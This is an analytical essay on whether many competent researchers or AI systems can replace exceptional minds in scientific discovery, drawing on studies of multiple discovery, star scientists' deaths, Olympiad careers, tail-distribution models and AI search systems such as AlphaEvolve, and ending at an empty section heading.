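The sociologist Robert Merton counted 261 cases of multiple discovery in 1961, according to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, which also describes more recent ones. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959, and Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle independently invented the jet engine in the 1930s. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) adds many examples from mathematics, where researchers rarely have to wait for equipment. One is Cook's theorem, a founding result of theoretical computer science, which Leonid Levin found independently in the Soviet Union.

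Merton went further than Ogburn and Thomas. He argued that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. Part of his evidence was that Henry Cavendish left many results unpublished when he died in 1810, and other scientists later made the same discoveries without having seen his. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem.

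But a list of multiple discoveries leaves out any discovery that nobody else was close to making. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton's answer was that most discoveries with a single discoverer would have been multiples if one person hadn't published first, because rivals stop working on a result once it is in print. Scientists' anxiety about being first suggests that they think they have rivals. That is reasonable evidence about crowded fields, but the general claim is very hard to test, because any discovery with only one discoverer can be explained in the same way.

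A simple chance model helps to show what the lists are missing. Suppose there are 1,000 possible discoveries and a great many equally able researchers, each with a tiny chance of making any one of them. If μ is the average number of people who independently make each discovery, the proportion that exactly k people make is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

| Average number of discoverers (μ) | Discoveries nobody makes | One discoverer | Two or more |
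|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 607 | 303 | 90 |
| 1 | 368 | 368 | 264 |
| 3 | 50 | 149 | 801 |

With an average of one discoverer per possible discovery, more than half of the discoveries made have only one discoverer, although nobody in the model is exceptional. A single discoverer is therefore not proof of genius. The 264 multiples don't show that discoveries are inevitable, because another 368 possible discoveries were never made. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes only multiples. To find out how common multiples are, researchers would have to choose a set of discoveries first and then look for other people who made each one.

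The counts also depend on what qualifies as the same invention. James Rumsey's steamboat moved by jetting water, while Robert Fulton's used paddle wheels. A list that treated them as different inventions would be shorter.

Even a discovery that someone else is bound to make may have to wait a long time. Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and three botanists arrived at them again around 1900. Genetics did not need Mendel in the long run, but 34 years is most of a scientific career. (As it happened, hardly anyone used his lead.)

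Merton still thought that ability mattered. His 1961 paper described at least 32 discoveries by the physicist Lord Kelvin that other scientists, 30 in total, also made independently. On this view, a genius does alone what would otherwise take many scientists. But those 30 included Hermann von Helmholtz and Henri Poincaré, who were exceptional themselves, so the case gives only some support to the idea that enough ordinary experts could replace a genius.

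### When scientists die or lose their posts

Premature deaths offer a more direct test of how a field develops without its leading scientist. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) began with 12,935 elite American life scientists, about 5 percent of the profession, identified by major grants or prizes, unusually high citation counts, or similar distinctions. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research.

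Azoulay and colleagues looked at the papers that each of these scientists had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life. For each paper, they used a search algorithm to find others on closely related topics, and treated these as a small subfield. They then compared 3,076 subfields that had lost a star with 31,142 similar ones whose stars were still alive, leaving the stars' own papers out of the counts.

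After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published 20.7 percent fewer papers in the subfield than they otherwise would have, while everyone else published 8.6 percent more. Co-authors had written only about 11 percent of the subfield's papers, so the total rose by about 5 percent, although a rise of that size could be due to chance.

The extra papers were not minor ones:

| Citations received by the paper | Change in papers by people who had never worked with the star |
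|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% (could easily be chance) |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

Most of the scientists behind this increase had done little or no work in the subfield before. They studied its central topics, but they drew on more recent research and were less likely to build on the star's work. The star's presence alone had apparently deterred them. Only three of the 452 stars had recently served on a panel that awarded government grants and only three had edited a journal, so few could have kept rivals out directly. Papers by newcomers rose by about 13 percent after the deaths of the more highly cited stars, but only about 4 percent after those of the others.

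So capable people outside these subfields could do important work in them, and progress continued after a leading scientist died. This is good evidence that a field doesn't depend on its current leaders, but weaker evidence about whether it ever needed them. The stars' median age at death was 61, by which time most scientists have already done their most cited work. A field that loses its founder after thirty years has already benefited from the founder's work.

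The increase may also overstate the overall gain, because the newcomers came from other fields, which may have lost good papers, and the counts exclude whatever the stars would have written had they lived. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the new work did not radically disrupt the subfields it entered. They studied biomedical research in a period when its basic framework was settled, and they warn against applying the results to fields with very different research teams.

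*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares how much scientists and facilities mattered to the output of German university departments. From 1933, the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars, so some departments lost many people while others lost none. Allied bombing later destroyed some departments' buildings and spared others. Losing 10 percent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the effect lasted, while losing 10 percent of its facilities caused a temporary drop of 0.05 standard deviations.

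If departments' output followed a bell curve, a loss of 0.2 standard deviations would move a department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and a loss of 0.05 to the 48th. Waldinger explains in a summary for the London School of Economics that losing star scientists was especially damaging. He adds that the results may not apply today because science now relies much more on expensive equipment.

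Most of the damage probably came from losing the dismissed scientists' own work. An early version of *Peer Effects in Science*, which also uses the dismissals, found that professors who stayed were no less productive after losing good colleagues in their own department. Doctoral students did suffer, and professors' work depended strongly on the quality of their co-authors, wherever those co-authors worked. An exceptional co-author therefore seems to matter more to a professor's work than an exceptional colleague in the same department.

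Many of the dismissed scientists continued their work abroad, so a department's loss was not necessarily a loss to science. In *German Jewish Emigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger studied chemists who went to the United States. Patenting by US inventors rose by 31 percent in the émigrés' research fields, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Because the émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway, they also based their estimate on the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, and still found a substantial increase.

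The émigrés had this effect mainly by attracting new researchers to their fields, but in the American life sciences, new researchers arrived after a star had died. The two findings are compatible if a leading scientist is most valuable where few people share their knowledge. A chemist from Berlin could teach Americans things they could not easily have learned from anyone nearby, whereas an eminent biologist's methods were already published and known to former students. If so, exceptional people contribute most when they open a field, and less as others catch up.

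### Does ability predict discovery?

Studies of geniuses usually start with people who have already succeeded, so they can't show how many equally able people did not. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, avoided this problem by tracing the later careers of all 4,710 people who competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad between 1981 and 2000, including those who never became mathematicians. The Olympiad is an annual contest for secondary-school students, scored out of 42 points.

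Participants with higher scores did better on every measure of later success in mathematics. The table shows the difference associated with ten extra points, among people from the same country and the same year's contest:

| Outcome | Average for all participants | Difference for ten more points |
|---|---|---|
| PhD in mathematics | 22% | about 10 percentage points |
| Invited speaker at the main international congress | 1% | about 1 point |
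| Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics | 0.2% | about 0.3 points |

The difference is larger, relative to the average, for rarer achievements. Ten extra points are associated with an increase equal to less than half the average chance of earning a PhD, but one and a half times the average chance of winning a Fields Medal. Points on the hardest problems were also better predictors than points on the easier ones. An Olympiad gold medallist was fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal as someone with a PhD from one of the world's ten leading mathematics departments.

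The figures for the Fields Medal are rough, because 0.2 percent of the participants is only about nine people. But the pattern is consistent, and it counts against the idea that major discoveries are a by-product of ordinary expert work. Differences between the participants still mattered, even though all of them were among the best young mathematicians in their countries.

Agarwal and Gaule use "talent" to mean the ability to solve problems as a teenager, whether innate or learned through practice. A high score might also help a career directly, for example by impressing a university. Mathematics is probably the field where a test can most closely resemble research, so a similar contest in biology might predict much less.

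Opportunity also mattered. Participants from low-income countries published 34 percent fewer mathematics papers and received 56 percent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. They were also about half as likely to earn a PhD from a leading department. If participants from poorer countries had been as productive as those from rich ones, the whole group would have published about 10 percent more papers and received 17 percent more citations.

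This does not count people who never reached the contest. High-income countries have about 15 percent of the world's population but supplied 48 percent of the participants and 64 percent of the gold medallists. In a later paper, Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang recommend using Olympiads to find future innovators early, but many of the most able children will never hear of one.

Intelligence appears much less important in a study of Finnish inventors. In *Living the American Dream in Finland*, a preliminary draft, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues (2016) combined census and patent records with military conscripts' IQ test results to study what predicted whether someone became an inventor. Of the variation they could explain, the person's own education accounted for 81.7 percent and IQ for 16.8 percent.

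The 16.8 percent is IQ's share of the variation that the statistical model explains, not of all the differences between inventors and other people. If the model explained a tenth of the total variation, for example, IQ would account for less than 2 percent of the total. However, intelligence also helps people complete a demanding degree, so some of its effect may be counted under education. The study also counts anyone with a patent as an inventor, and most patents are worth little. It is quite possible that a moderately clever engineer can get a patent but very few people can make a major discovery, and the Olympiad results suggest this kind of difference.

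Family background affects who gets the chance to invent. In Finland, people with richer parents were more likely to become inventors, mostly because they had more education. Agarwal and Gaule cite research finding that in the United States, children from the richest 1 percent of families are ten times as likely to become inventors as those from families with below-median incomes.

Discovery is only part of economic change, and the ability to use new technology may be more common than the ability to make discoveries. In *Human Capital and Industrialization* (2015), Mara Squicciarini and Nico Voigtländer compared French cities by their number of subscribers per person to the *Encyclopédie*, an eighteenth-century reference work that described crafts and manufacturing in detail. Cities with more subscribers grew faster once French industrialisation began, but cities with higher literacy did not.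 An 1840s survey of firms suggests that educated elites made modern industries more productive.

Subscriptions were expensive, so they may partly reflect wealth, although the link with growth remained after Squicciarini and Voigtländer controlled for other differences between cities. The results suggest that a well-educated minority mattered more for growth than general literacy did, but they provide little evidence about genius. The typical subscriber was probably a lawyer, an official or a prosperous manufacturer. French industry seems to have benefited from having many such people, whose abilities were closer to those of a competent expert than to peak ability.

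### Is biology short of talent?

Amodei argues that the supply of exceptional talent limits progress in biology. He estimates that the field produces about one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. Together, he estimates, these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. He bases these estimates on his judgment as someone who used to work in the field, not on measurement.

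If he is right, very few people ever make such a discovery. American medical schools alone employed more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015. If each discovery were made by a single member of that group, about one in 5,000 of them would make one in a forty-year career.

Amodei thinks the rate of major breakthroughs could be at least ten times higher if there were many more talented, creative researchers. He thinks a shortage of talent limits the rate because the same few people often make these breakthroughs, people could have made them years earlier, and the successful projects were often small.

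Repeated success by the same people suggests skill, which fits the Olympiad results and the Q-model of scientific careers. But repeated success, like a high Q, may also reflect reputation and resources. The 452 stars who died had received an average of $16.6 million each in government grants. After they died, other people wrote more of the most highly cited papers in their subfields, so some of the stars' advantage may have come from their position.

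Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR. He writes that biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. This overstates the delay, because although researchers noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987, no experiment confirmed that they were part of an immune system until 2007. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier published their method for cutting chosen pieces of DNA in 2012, and Virginijus Šikšnys's group in Lithuania independently reported much the same result within months. Once biologists understood how the system worked, more than one group quickly thought of using it.

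Cleverer scientists might still have worked out the sequences' function much sooner, so the case doesn't refute Amodei. But it fits Merton's account at least as well, because the discovery came soon after the necessary knowledge existed and enough people were paying attention.

Amodei also mentions discoveries that were delayed because other scientists would not support them, such as the work behind mRNA vaccines. These cases count more against his conclusion than for it, because the talented person already had the right idea but lacked a grant committee willing to back it. Outsiders are also reluctant to enter a subfield while its star scientist is alive, which is a similar problem. Adding more talented people would help less if they faced the same committees and stars.

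Finally, he argues that ingenuity must matter more than money because successful projects were often cheap, improvised or an afterthought. Waldinger's results support this for the 1930s, when losing scientists did far more harm than losing buildings. But small projects could produce most discoveries simply because there are so many of them. Suppose 1,000 small projects each have a 1 percent chance of a major discovery, and 20 large ones each have a 10 percent chance. On average, the small projects would produce ten discoveries and the large ones two, even though each large project is ten times as likely to succeed.

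The evidence moderately supports Amodei's view. Ability matters, especially for the rarest results, and the world wastes much of it. It is less clear that a shortage of able people, rather than of opportunities for them, holds biology back.

Amodei's argument also combines two remedies. One is to have many more researchers as good as today's best biologists. The other is for scientists to be "smarter and better at making connections" than they are now. AI could provide the first by matching today's best biologists and running in many copies, but it would have to surpass them to provide the second. The evidence he gives concerns what the best human biologists have achieved, so it mainly supports the first.

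He does not expect unlimited gains from either. He predicts that powerful AI could deliver the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, but he is very skeptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### Good students and new questions

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, replied to Amodei in March 2025 with *The Einstein AI model*. He agrees that breakthroughs are rare, perhaps one or two a year, and that they account for most scientific progress, but he disagrees about what kind of ability produces them. He thinks great discoverers differ from good students in more than degree, because they ask questions that nobody else has thought of or dared to ask, and they doubt what they have learned.

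Wolf uses his own career as an example. He had always been a top student and could often guess what a teacher would ask in an exam. When he began a PhD, he was shocked to find that he was a mediocre researcher who struggled to come up with anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks AI companies are building systems with the same weakness, because they train and test these systems on questions that already have answers. Unless that changes, he expects "a country of yes-men on servers" rather than a country of geniuses.

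The Olympiad study is evidence against the stronger version of this argument. An Olympiad is a test with known answers, the kind Wolf's good student excels at, yet high scores predicted the most original careers in mathematics better than they predicted ordinary ones. But the study is also consistent with his point. Almost none of the gold medallists won a Fields Medal, so exam ability may be very helpful to a great mathematician without being enough. Agarwal and Gaule note that research includes forming new concepts and hypotheses, which the contest does not test.

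Wolf's historical examples are weaker than they look. He mentions that Einstein failed his first entrance exam for the Swiss Federal Polytechnic in Zurich, but Einstein was 16, about two years younger than the usual age, and he did well in mathematics and physics. He also gives CRISPR as a case of someone asking a question that others had missed for 25 years. But Šikšnys's group was asking much the same question at the same time, so several people can arrive at a new question independently, just as they can arrive at an answer.

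Wolf draws his distinction more clearly with the strategy game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo astonished expert players with a move, known as move 37, against the champion Lee Sedol. Wolf considers it an excellent solution to a problem that the rules of Go already defined. For him, an achievement like Einstein's would be to invent a game as good as Go, a comparison he repeated to Fortune (2025) that June. He expected AI to produce at least one proof more elegant than the best mathematicians' work, but said this would not be the kind of breakthrough he meant. In mathematics, such a breakthrough might connect two unrelated areas and open a new field of research.

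Since then, AI systems have settled several famous open problems in mathematics, so Wolf's remark that language models had not generated any new knowledge is out of date. Some of the results also disproved widely held beliefs, which one would not expect from a yes-man. But mathematicians had already asked most of the questions, so these results don't show whether AI can choose important new ones. That may matter less economically than Wolf suggests, because people can keep choosing the questions while AI looks for the answers. Medicine and engineering have many unanswered questions that are already known to be important.

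Wolf suggests a direct test of whether AI can ask new questions. Researchers would choose a recent discovery that a model could not have learned about, give the model the subject, and see whether it began to ask the questions that led to the discovery. He admits that this would be difficult, because developers train most models on nearly everything that people have written. A fair test would also need to count the bad questions, since a model that asked a million questions would probably ask the right one.

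## Can many competent attempts replace one exceptional mind?

Many competent attempts can replace one exceptional mind if that mind's advantage on each attempt is not too large. Suppose each attempt at a discovery is a draw from a distribution of possible results, and a breakthrough is any result above a high threshold. If an exceptional scientist succeeds three times as often per attempt as a competent one, three competent scientists can match that scientist. But if the exceptional scientist succeeds 100,000 times as often, hardly any field has enough competent people to make up the difference. The size of the advantage depends largely on how quickly results in the upper tail of the distribution become rarer as they get better.

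Take a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure results in standard deviations above an ordinary expert's average. An ordinary expert's chance of exceeding a threshold t is 1 − Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the share of the distribution below t. For someone whose average is one standard deviation higher, the threshold is only t − 1 away, so

advantage = [1 − Φ(t − 1)] / [1 − Φ(t)]

| Threshold (t) | Attempts per success, ordinary expert | Attempts per success, one standard deviation better | Advantage |
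|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 741 | 44 | 17 times |
| 4 | 31,600 | 741 | 43 times |
| 5 | 3.5 million | 31,600 | 110 times |

The advantage grows with the threshold because the bell curve falls by a larger factor with each standard deviation above the mean. Its height at t − 1 is e^(t − 1/2) times its height at t, so raising the threshold by one standard deviation multiplies the advantage by about 2.5.

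In a Pareto distribution with tail index α, the chance that a result is worth at least V is (m/V)^α, where m is the smallest possible value. If a better mind doubles the value of every result, m becomes 2m and

advantage = (2m/V)^α / (m/V)^α = 2^α

Because V cancels out, the better mind has the same relative advantage at any threshold above 2m. When α is 1.5, it succeeds 2.8 times as often as an ordinary expert, so three ordinary experts could replace it even for the rarest discoveries.

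These two examples define "better" differently, since one adds a standard deviation and the other doubles every result. But the shape of the tail matters even under a single definition. Suppose results follow a log-normal distribution, and their natural logarithms have a standard deviation of 1. Doubling every result then makes someone 15 times as likely to produce a result worth at least 55 times the original median, and 29 times as likely to produce one worth at least 148 times that median.

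The evidence on careers looks more like the normal or log-normal case. In the Q-model of physicists' citations, a physicist with four times the typical Q is over 100 times as likely to write a paper with at least 250 citations. With a Pareto index of 1.5, the advantage would be only eightfold. Higher Mathematical Olympiad scores also raised the chance of a Fields Medal by a larger proportion than the chance of a PhD. In a Pareto distribution, both chances would rise by the same proportion. Neither comparison is a clean test, because reputation and opportunity also affect citations and prizes.

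More variable results can raise the chance of a breakthrough as much as a higher average can. With a threshold of 4 standard deviations, someone whose results vary by a third more but are no better on average has the same chance of a breakthrough as someone whose average is one standard deviation higher. A slightly erratic expert could therefore be worth 43 steady ones, as long as the bad results do little harm.

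### Growth from repeated draws

Economists have built theories of growth on the same idea. In the model of Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, researchers sample new production techniques and the economy uses the best one found so far for each product. As the best technique improves, fewer samples beat it. Kortum uses this to explain why patenting stayed roughly constant over forty years in which the number of researchers rose sharply. If the techniques follow a Pareto distribution, then

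productivity growth = growth in the total number of samples / α

If the total number of samples grows by 3 percent a year and α is 1.5, productivity grows by 2 percent a year.

*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) observes that new ideas are often combinations of old ones. It concludes that people's ability to turn possible ideas into usable ones ultimately limits growth more than their ability to think of them. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of innovation, gives an example. A hundred ideas make 4,950 pairs. If 1 percent of the pairs work, that adds 49 ideas, which create 6,076 new pairs to test. The numbers rise slowly at first, but by the sixth period there are 153 million untested pairs. If each test costs $1 million, the entire US economy of 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year. More testing capacity would then speed up progress even if none of the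 testers was exceptional.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) combines the two approaches. Jones proves that after K independent draws, the chance that the next one will beat the best so far is about 1/K on average, whatever the distribution. The distribution's tail affects how much each new record improves on the last. Under a Pareto distribution with an α of 1.5, going from a thousand draws to a million makes the typical best result 100 times as valuable. Under a normal distribution, the same increase raises the typical best result only from 3.2 to 4.8 standard deviations above the average.

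Jones points out that growth can still be steady with thin tails because combinations multiply so quickly. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, which is about a thousand for 10 ingredients and a billion for 30. With a thin-tailed exponential distribution, the best of K draws rises in proportion to the logarithm of K, which for 2^N recipes is proportional to N. Productivity then grows at the same rate as the number of ingredients whose recipes researchers have evaluated. With a normal distribution, it grows at half that rate.

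The two models make different predictions about patents. In Kortum's model, each new record is a proportional improvement on the last, so a constant number of records each year produces steady growth. In Jones's, new records are small improvements, so steady growth requires more of them every year. Jones notes that the number of breakthrough patents, as measured by Kelly and colleagues, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century while growth in income per person remained fairly stable. He thinks this favours his model, although he grants that changes in patent law make the counts hard to compare over time.

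Thin tails seem to conflict with the very unequal financial returns to inventions. Jones acknowledges that his model needs some other explanation for lasting differences in productivity between firms. One possibility is that a slightly better product can win a whole market, so small technical differences lead to huge differences in profit. If so, we can infer little about the distribution of draws from the distribution of profits.

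Jones's model also doesn't rule out that exceptional judgment matters. Jones assumes that researchers can evaluate every recipe made from the ingredients they have studied, but 266 ingredients make about as many recipes as there are atoms in the observable universe. He replies that people can dismiss most bad combinations at a glance, such as chicken ice cream, an example from the economist George Akerlof. He also quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind. But some people may be much better at this filtering than others, which would give them an advantage. Researchers are all alike in the model, so it can't show whether ordinary ones could replace the best.

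### When repetition works

Repeated attempts help only if they differ from one another, if somebody can recognise a good result, and if testing is cheap.

Suppose one idea in 10,000 succeeds. Ten thousand different ideas have a 63 percent chance of including at least one success. If the 10,000 attempts are 100 ideas repeated 100 times each, the chance is only 1 percent. Such repetition is a particular risk with copies of one AI model.

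*Let the Barbarians In* (2025), a study of AI searches for better computer systems, found that the starting program strongly affected what the AI discovered. In one task, the search got stuck because the starting program was too simple. In another, a strong starting program limited exploration, and a simpler one led to better results. The study recommends starting from three to five different programs.

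Even when many attempts produce plenty of good results, it can be hard to pick them out. Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is right, and a checker accepts every right proposal but also 1 percent of the wrong ones. Out of a million proposals, it would accept 100 right ones and 9,999 wrong ones. Ten million proposals would give ten times as many of each, so an accepted proposal picked at random would still have only about a 1 percent chance of being right. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) cites a proof by Stroebl and colleagues that a checker's errors limit how much repeated sampling can help.

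More attempts can even make the final choice worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied a common method in which a language model writes many answers and a second model scores them to choose the best. Suppose the scores of right and wrong answers each follow a bell curve. Right answers have the higher average score, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With a few answers, the highest score probably belongs to a right one. With enough answers, some wrong one will get an exceptionally high score. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

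n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of correct and wrong answers and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.3, this happens after about 260 answers.

Whether a large number of attempts is affordable depends on the cost of testing each one. At a threshold of 4 standard deviations, an ordinary expert needs 31,600 attempts per success and the better mind needs 741. If a test costs a dollar, the difference hardly matters. If it costs $1 million, the ordinary expert's breakthrough costs about $32 billion and the better mind's costs $741 million. AI that made the thinking free would not reduce these testing costs.

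### Where AI search levels off

Mathematics and programming often meet these conditions because a computer can score each attempt automatically. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses this scoring. The system keeps a collection of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. A language model alters some of the better programs, an evaluator scores the new versions, and the process repeats.

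AlphaEvolve has set records on many problems, and other researchers have come close to it with open software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) applied a similar method to the problem of filling a grid with as many ones as possible without creating certain patterns. A computer can count the ones and check for the forbidden patterns. According to the paper, such methods work especially well when the goal is to find a complicated construction.

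Much of the benefit may come from repetition itself. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that simple methods, such as asking a language model for many independent programs and keeping the best, could rival elaborate evolutionary systems. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) compared ways of using 200 attempts to find better methods for a standard statistical calculation. On its very ill-conditioned problems, where small errors in the data can greatly change the answer, one long evolutionary run did about as well as ten short ones.

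*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs, each of 100 rounds, of four evolutionary systems on 16 tasks in mathematics and competitive programming. Progress typically came in a few jumps followed by long flat periods, and most attempts contributed nothing to the final result. In mathematics, the best program was typically only six steps away from the starting program. About 30 percent of the lines of code that the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier, and this share rose as the runs went on, so the number of attempts overstates the number of different ideas.

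Pelleriti and colleagues also tested whether the later rounds of the mathematical runs had found anything new. They took programs from partway through and adjusted only their numerical settings with a standard optimisation method, using 24 tests for each program. In 13 of 15 cases, this equalled or beat the best result of the full run. One run scored 0.521 after 100 rounds, but adjusting the settings of one of its earlier programs gave 0.886. Many of the late gains were therefore incremental and didn't require a language model. Edits that changed a program's basic structure were more likely than most to raise its score, but the systems spent more of their effort adjusting numbers.

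The jumps were fairly repeatable. For 36 of them, Pelleriti and colleagues gave a model the same instructions and context ten more times. The new programs were almost never identical to the original but typically achieved 76 percent of its score. This suggests much of a jump came from the position the search had already reached, and only part from luck. The study's five models were weaker than the best ones available by December 2026, so newer systems may waste fewer attempts.

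Even in these fields, an automatic score can mislead. On the programming problems, Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the winning programs with private tests the systems had not seen. Two of the four systems had fitted their programs too closely to the public tests on at least 30 percent of the problems. On one problem, a system improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, where another system gained 1,606. People may also need to do a lot of work before the search can begin. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

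Gains also level off for a mathematical reason. If a model has a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has less than a 1 percent chance of failing 500 times in a row. But a set of problems usually includes some that are much harder. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that if enough of the problems are nearly impossible for the model, the share left unsolved after k attempts falls only in proportion to k^(−a), even with a perfect checker. If a is 0.3, for example, making a hundred times as many attempts would still leave a quarter of the unsolved problems unsolved. A better model would help most with those remaining problems.

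### A counterexample that brute force would have missed

The Jacobian conjecture was a famous problem about polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using formulas built from addition and multiplication. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map that never sends two nearby points to the same place never sends any two points to the same place, and another polynomial map can reverse it.

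In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in a casual social media post. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* reports that he found it using the company's AI model Fable 5. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question. Ramos and colleagues checked the result with the proof-checking program Isabelle. Others published checks in Lean, a similar program, on the day of the announcement.

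The counterexample is a map that turns three numbers into three others. It sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. Anyone who knows some algebra can check this in a few minutes. Another short calculation shows that the map's Jacobian determinant equals −2 everywhere, which satisfies the conjecture's condition.

Testing a candidate therefore took little effort and was reliable, but finding one was hard. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. For a map of this complexity, about 1,300 terms of the determinant could be nonzero, and all of them have to cancel. Three general polynomials of the same degree as those in the map have only 360 adjustable coefficients, 120 each. Tao judged such a map "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

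A rough count supports him. The counterexample's coefficients are all whole numbers between −3 and 12. There are 25^360, or about 10^503, maps of the same degree with whole-number coefficients from −12 to 12. A computer checking a billion of them a second since the universe began would have covered almost none.

Mathematicians later found a geometric explanation that makes the example much less mysterious. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the original linear polynomial, so three different pairs give the same product. Tao shows how to adjust this multiplication so that nearby pairs always have different products. The last step is to take a three-dimensional slice. There are essentially three kinds to try, and one works.

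The right idea reduces a search among 10^503 possibilities to a choice among three. The explanation came after the discovery, so it doesn't show how Fable found the map. Fable may have tried many times, but its attempts can't have been random. Many attempts can replace an exceptional mind only if each has a reasonable chance of success, and for some problems that may require unusual mathematical judgment from a person or a machine.

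### Where human geniuses go when AI ones are plentiful

*Genius on Demand*, by Agrawal and colleagues, assumes that routine workers never create knowledge, so in its model no number of them can replace one exceptional mind. The model is more useful for asking who should do which work once AI can create knowledge too.

It places questions on a line from 0 to 1, with one known answer in the middle. A routine worker guesses from the known answer, and the guess gets less reliable for questions further away. A genius can answer any question exactly, but at a cost that rises with the square of the distance. At a distance d from the known answer, the value of their work is

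routine worker: 1 − d/q, or zero beyond a distance of q

genius: 1 − ηd²

Here q is how far existing knowledge remains useful, and η is how quickly the cost of creating knowledge rises. The same formula applies to AI geniuses, but with a separate η that Agrawal and colleagues assume is at least as high as the human one. The table uses invented values of 0.25 for q, 2 for the human η and 3 for the AI η.

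| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Before AI, a manager with only a few human geniuses would do best to give them questions at a distance of about 0.25, where routine workers are useless but a genius can still answer fairly easily. The most distant questions go unanswered. When AI geniuses become plentiful, they can take over the questions at 0.25, and the human geniuses move to the most distant ones, where their advantage over AI is greatest. Routine workers keep their existing tasks at first because organisations are slow to change, but in the long run the manager gives those tasks to AI as well.

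AI doesn't have to be nearly as good as a human genius for this last step. It replaces all routine workers if its η is no higher than 1/q², which is 16 in this example, or eight times the human figure. At that level, it could not usefully answer any question beyond the routine workers' range, but it would answer questions within that range at least as well as they do. So even in a model built around genius, such an AI could take over most existing knowledge work. This result depends on the assumption that AI geniuses are available in effectively unlimited numbers.

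The human geniuses' new role, working on the most distant questions, depends on the model's assumption that AI is no better than they are at creating knowledge. If AI had the lower η, its advantage would be greatest on those questions.

The model also assumes that a genius's answers are exact, so nobody has to check them. Agrawal and Gans dropped this assumption in a later essay. Wladawsky-Berger reports that they expect much of AI's problem-solving capacity to go unused if genius-level AI becomes cheap before organisations can test its proposals.

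Garicano (2025) focuses on this cost in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a comment on *Genius on Demand*. To use AI for a job, someone has to turn a messy need into a clear task, provide the right data, check the result and make it safe to pay for. Garicano calls the total cost of this work the "packaging cost". Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 60 percent of those it attempts, making an attempt worth $60 on average. If packaging costs $40, firms keep creating new tasks until they run short of computing power, but if it costs $70, they create none, regardless of how many AI geniuses are available.

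Garicano uses radiology as an example. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet Garicano reported in 2025 that radiologists' wages and the demand for them were at record highs. Patients and their scans vary, someone has to take legal responsibility, and much of a radiologist's value comes from managing and communicating with patients. A model that reads scans better than any human would still leave most of that work.

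## Would faster discovery by AI speed up economic growth?

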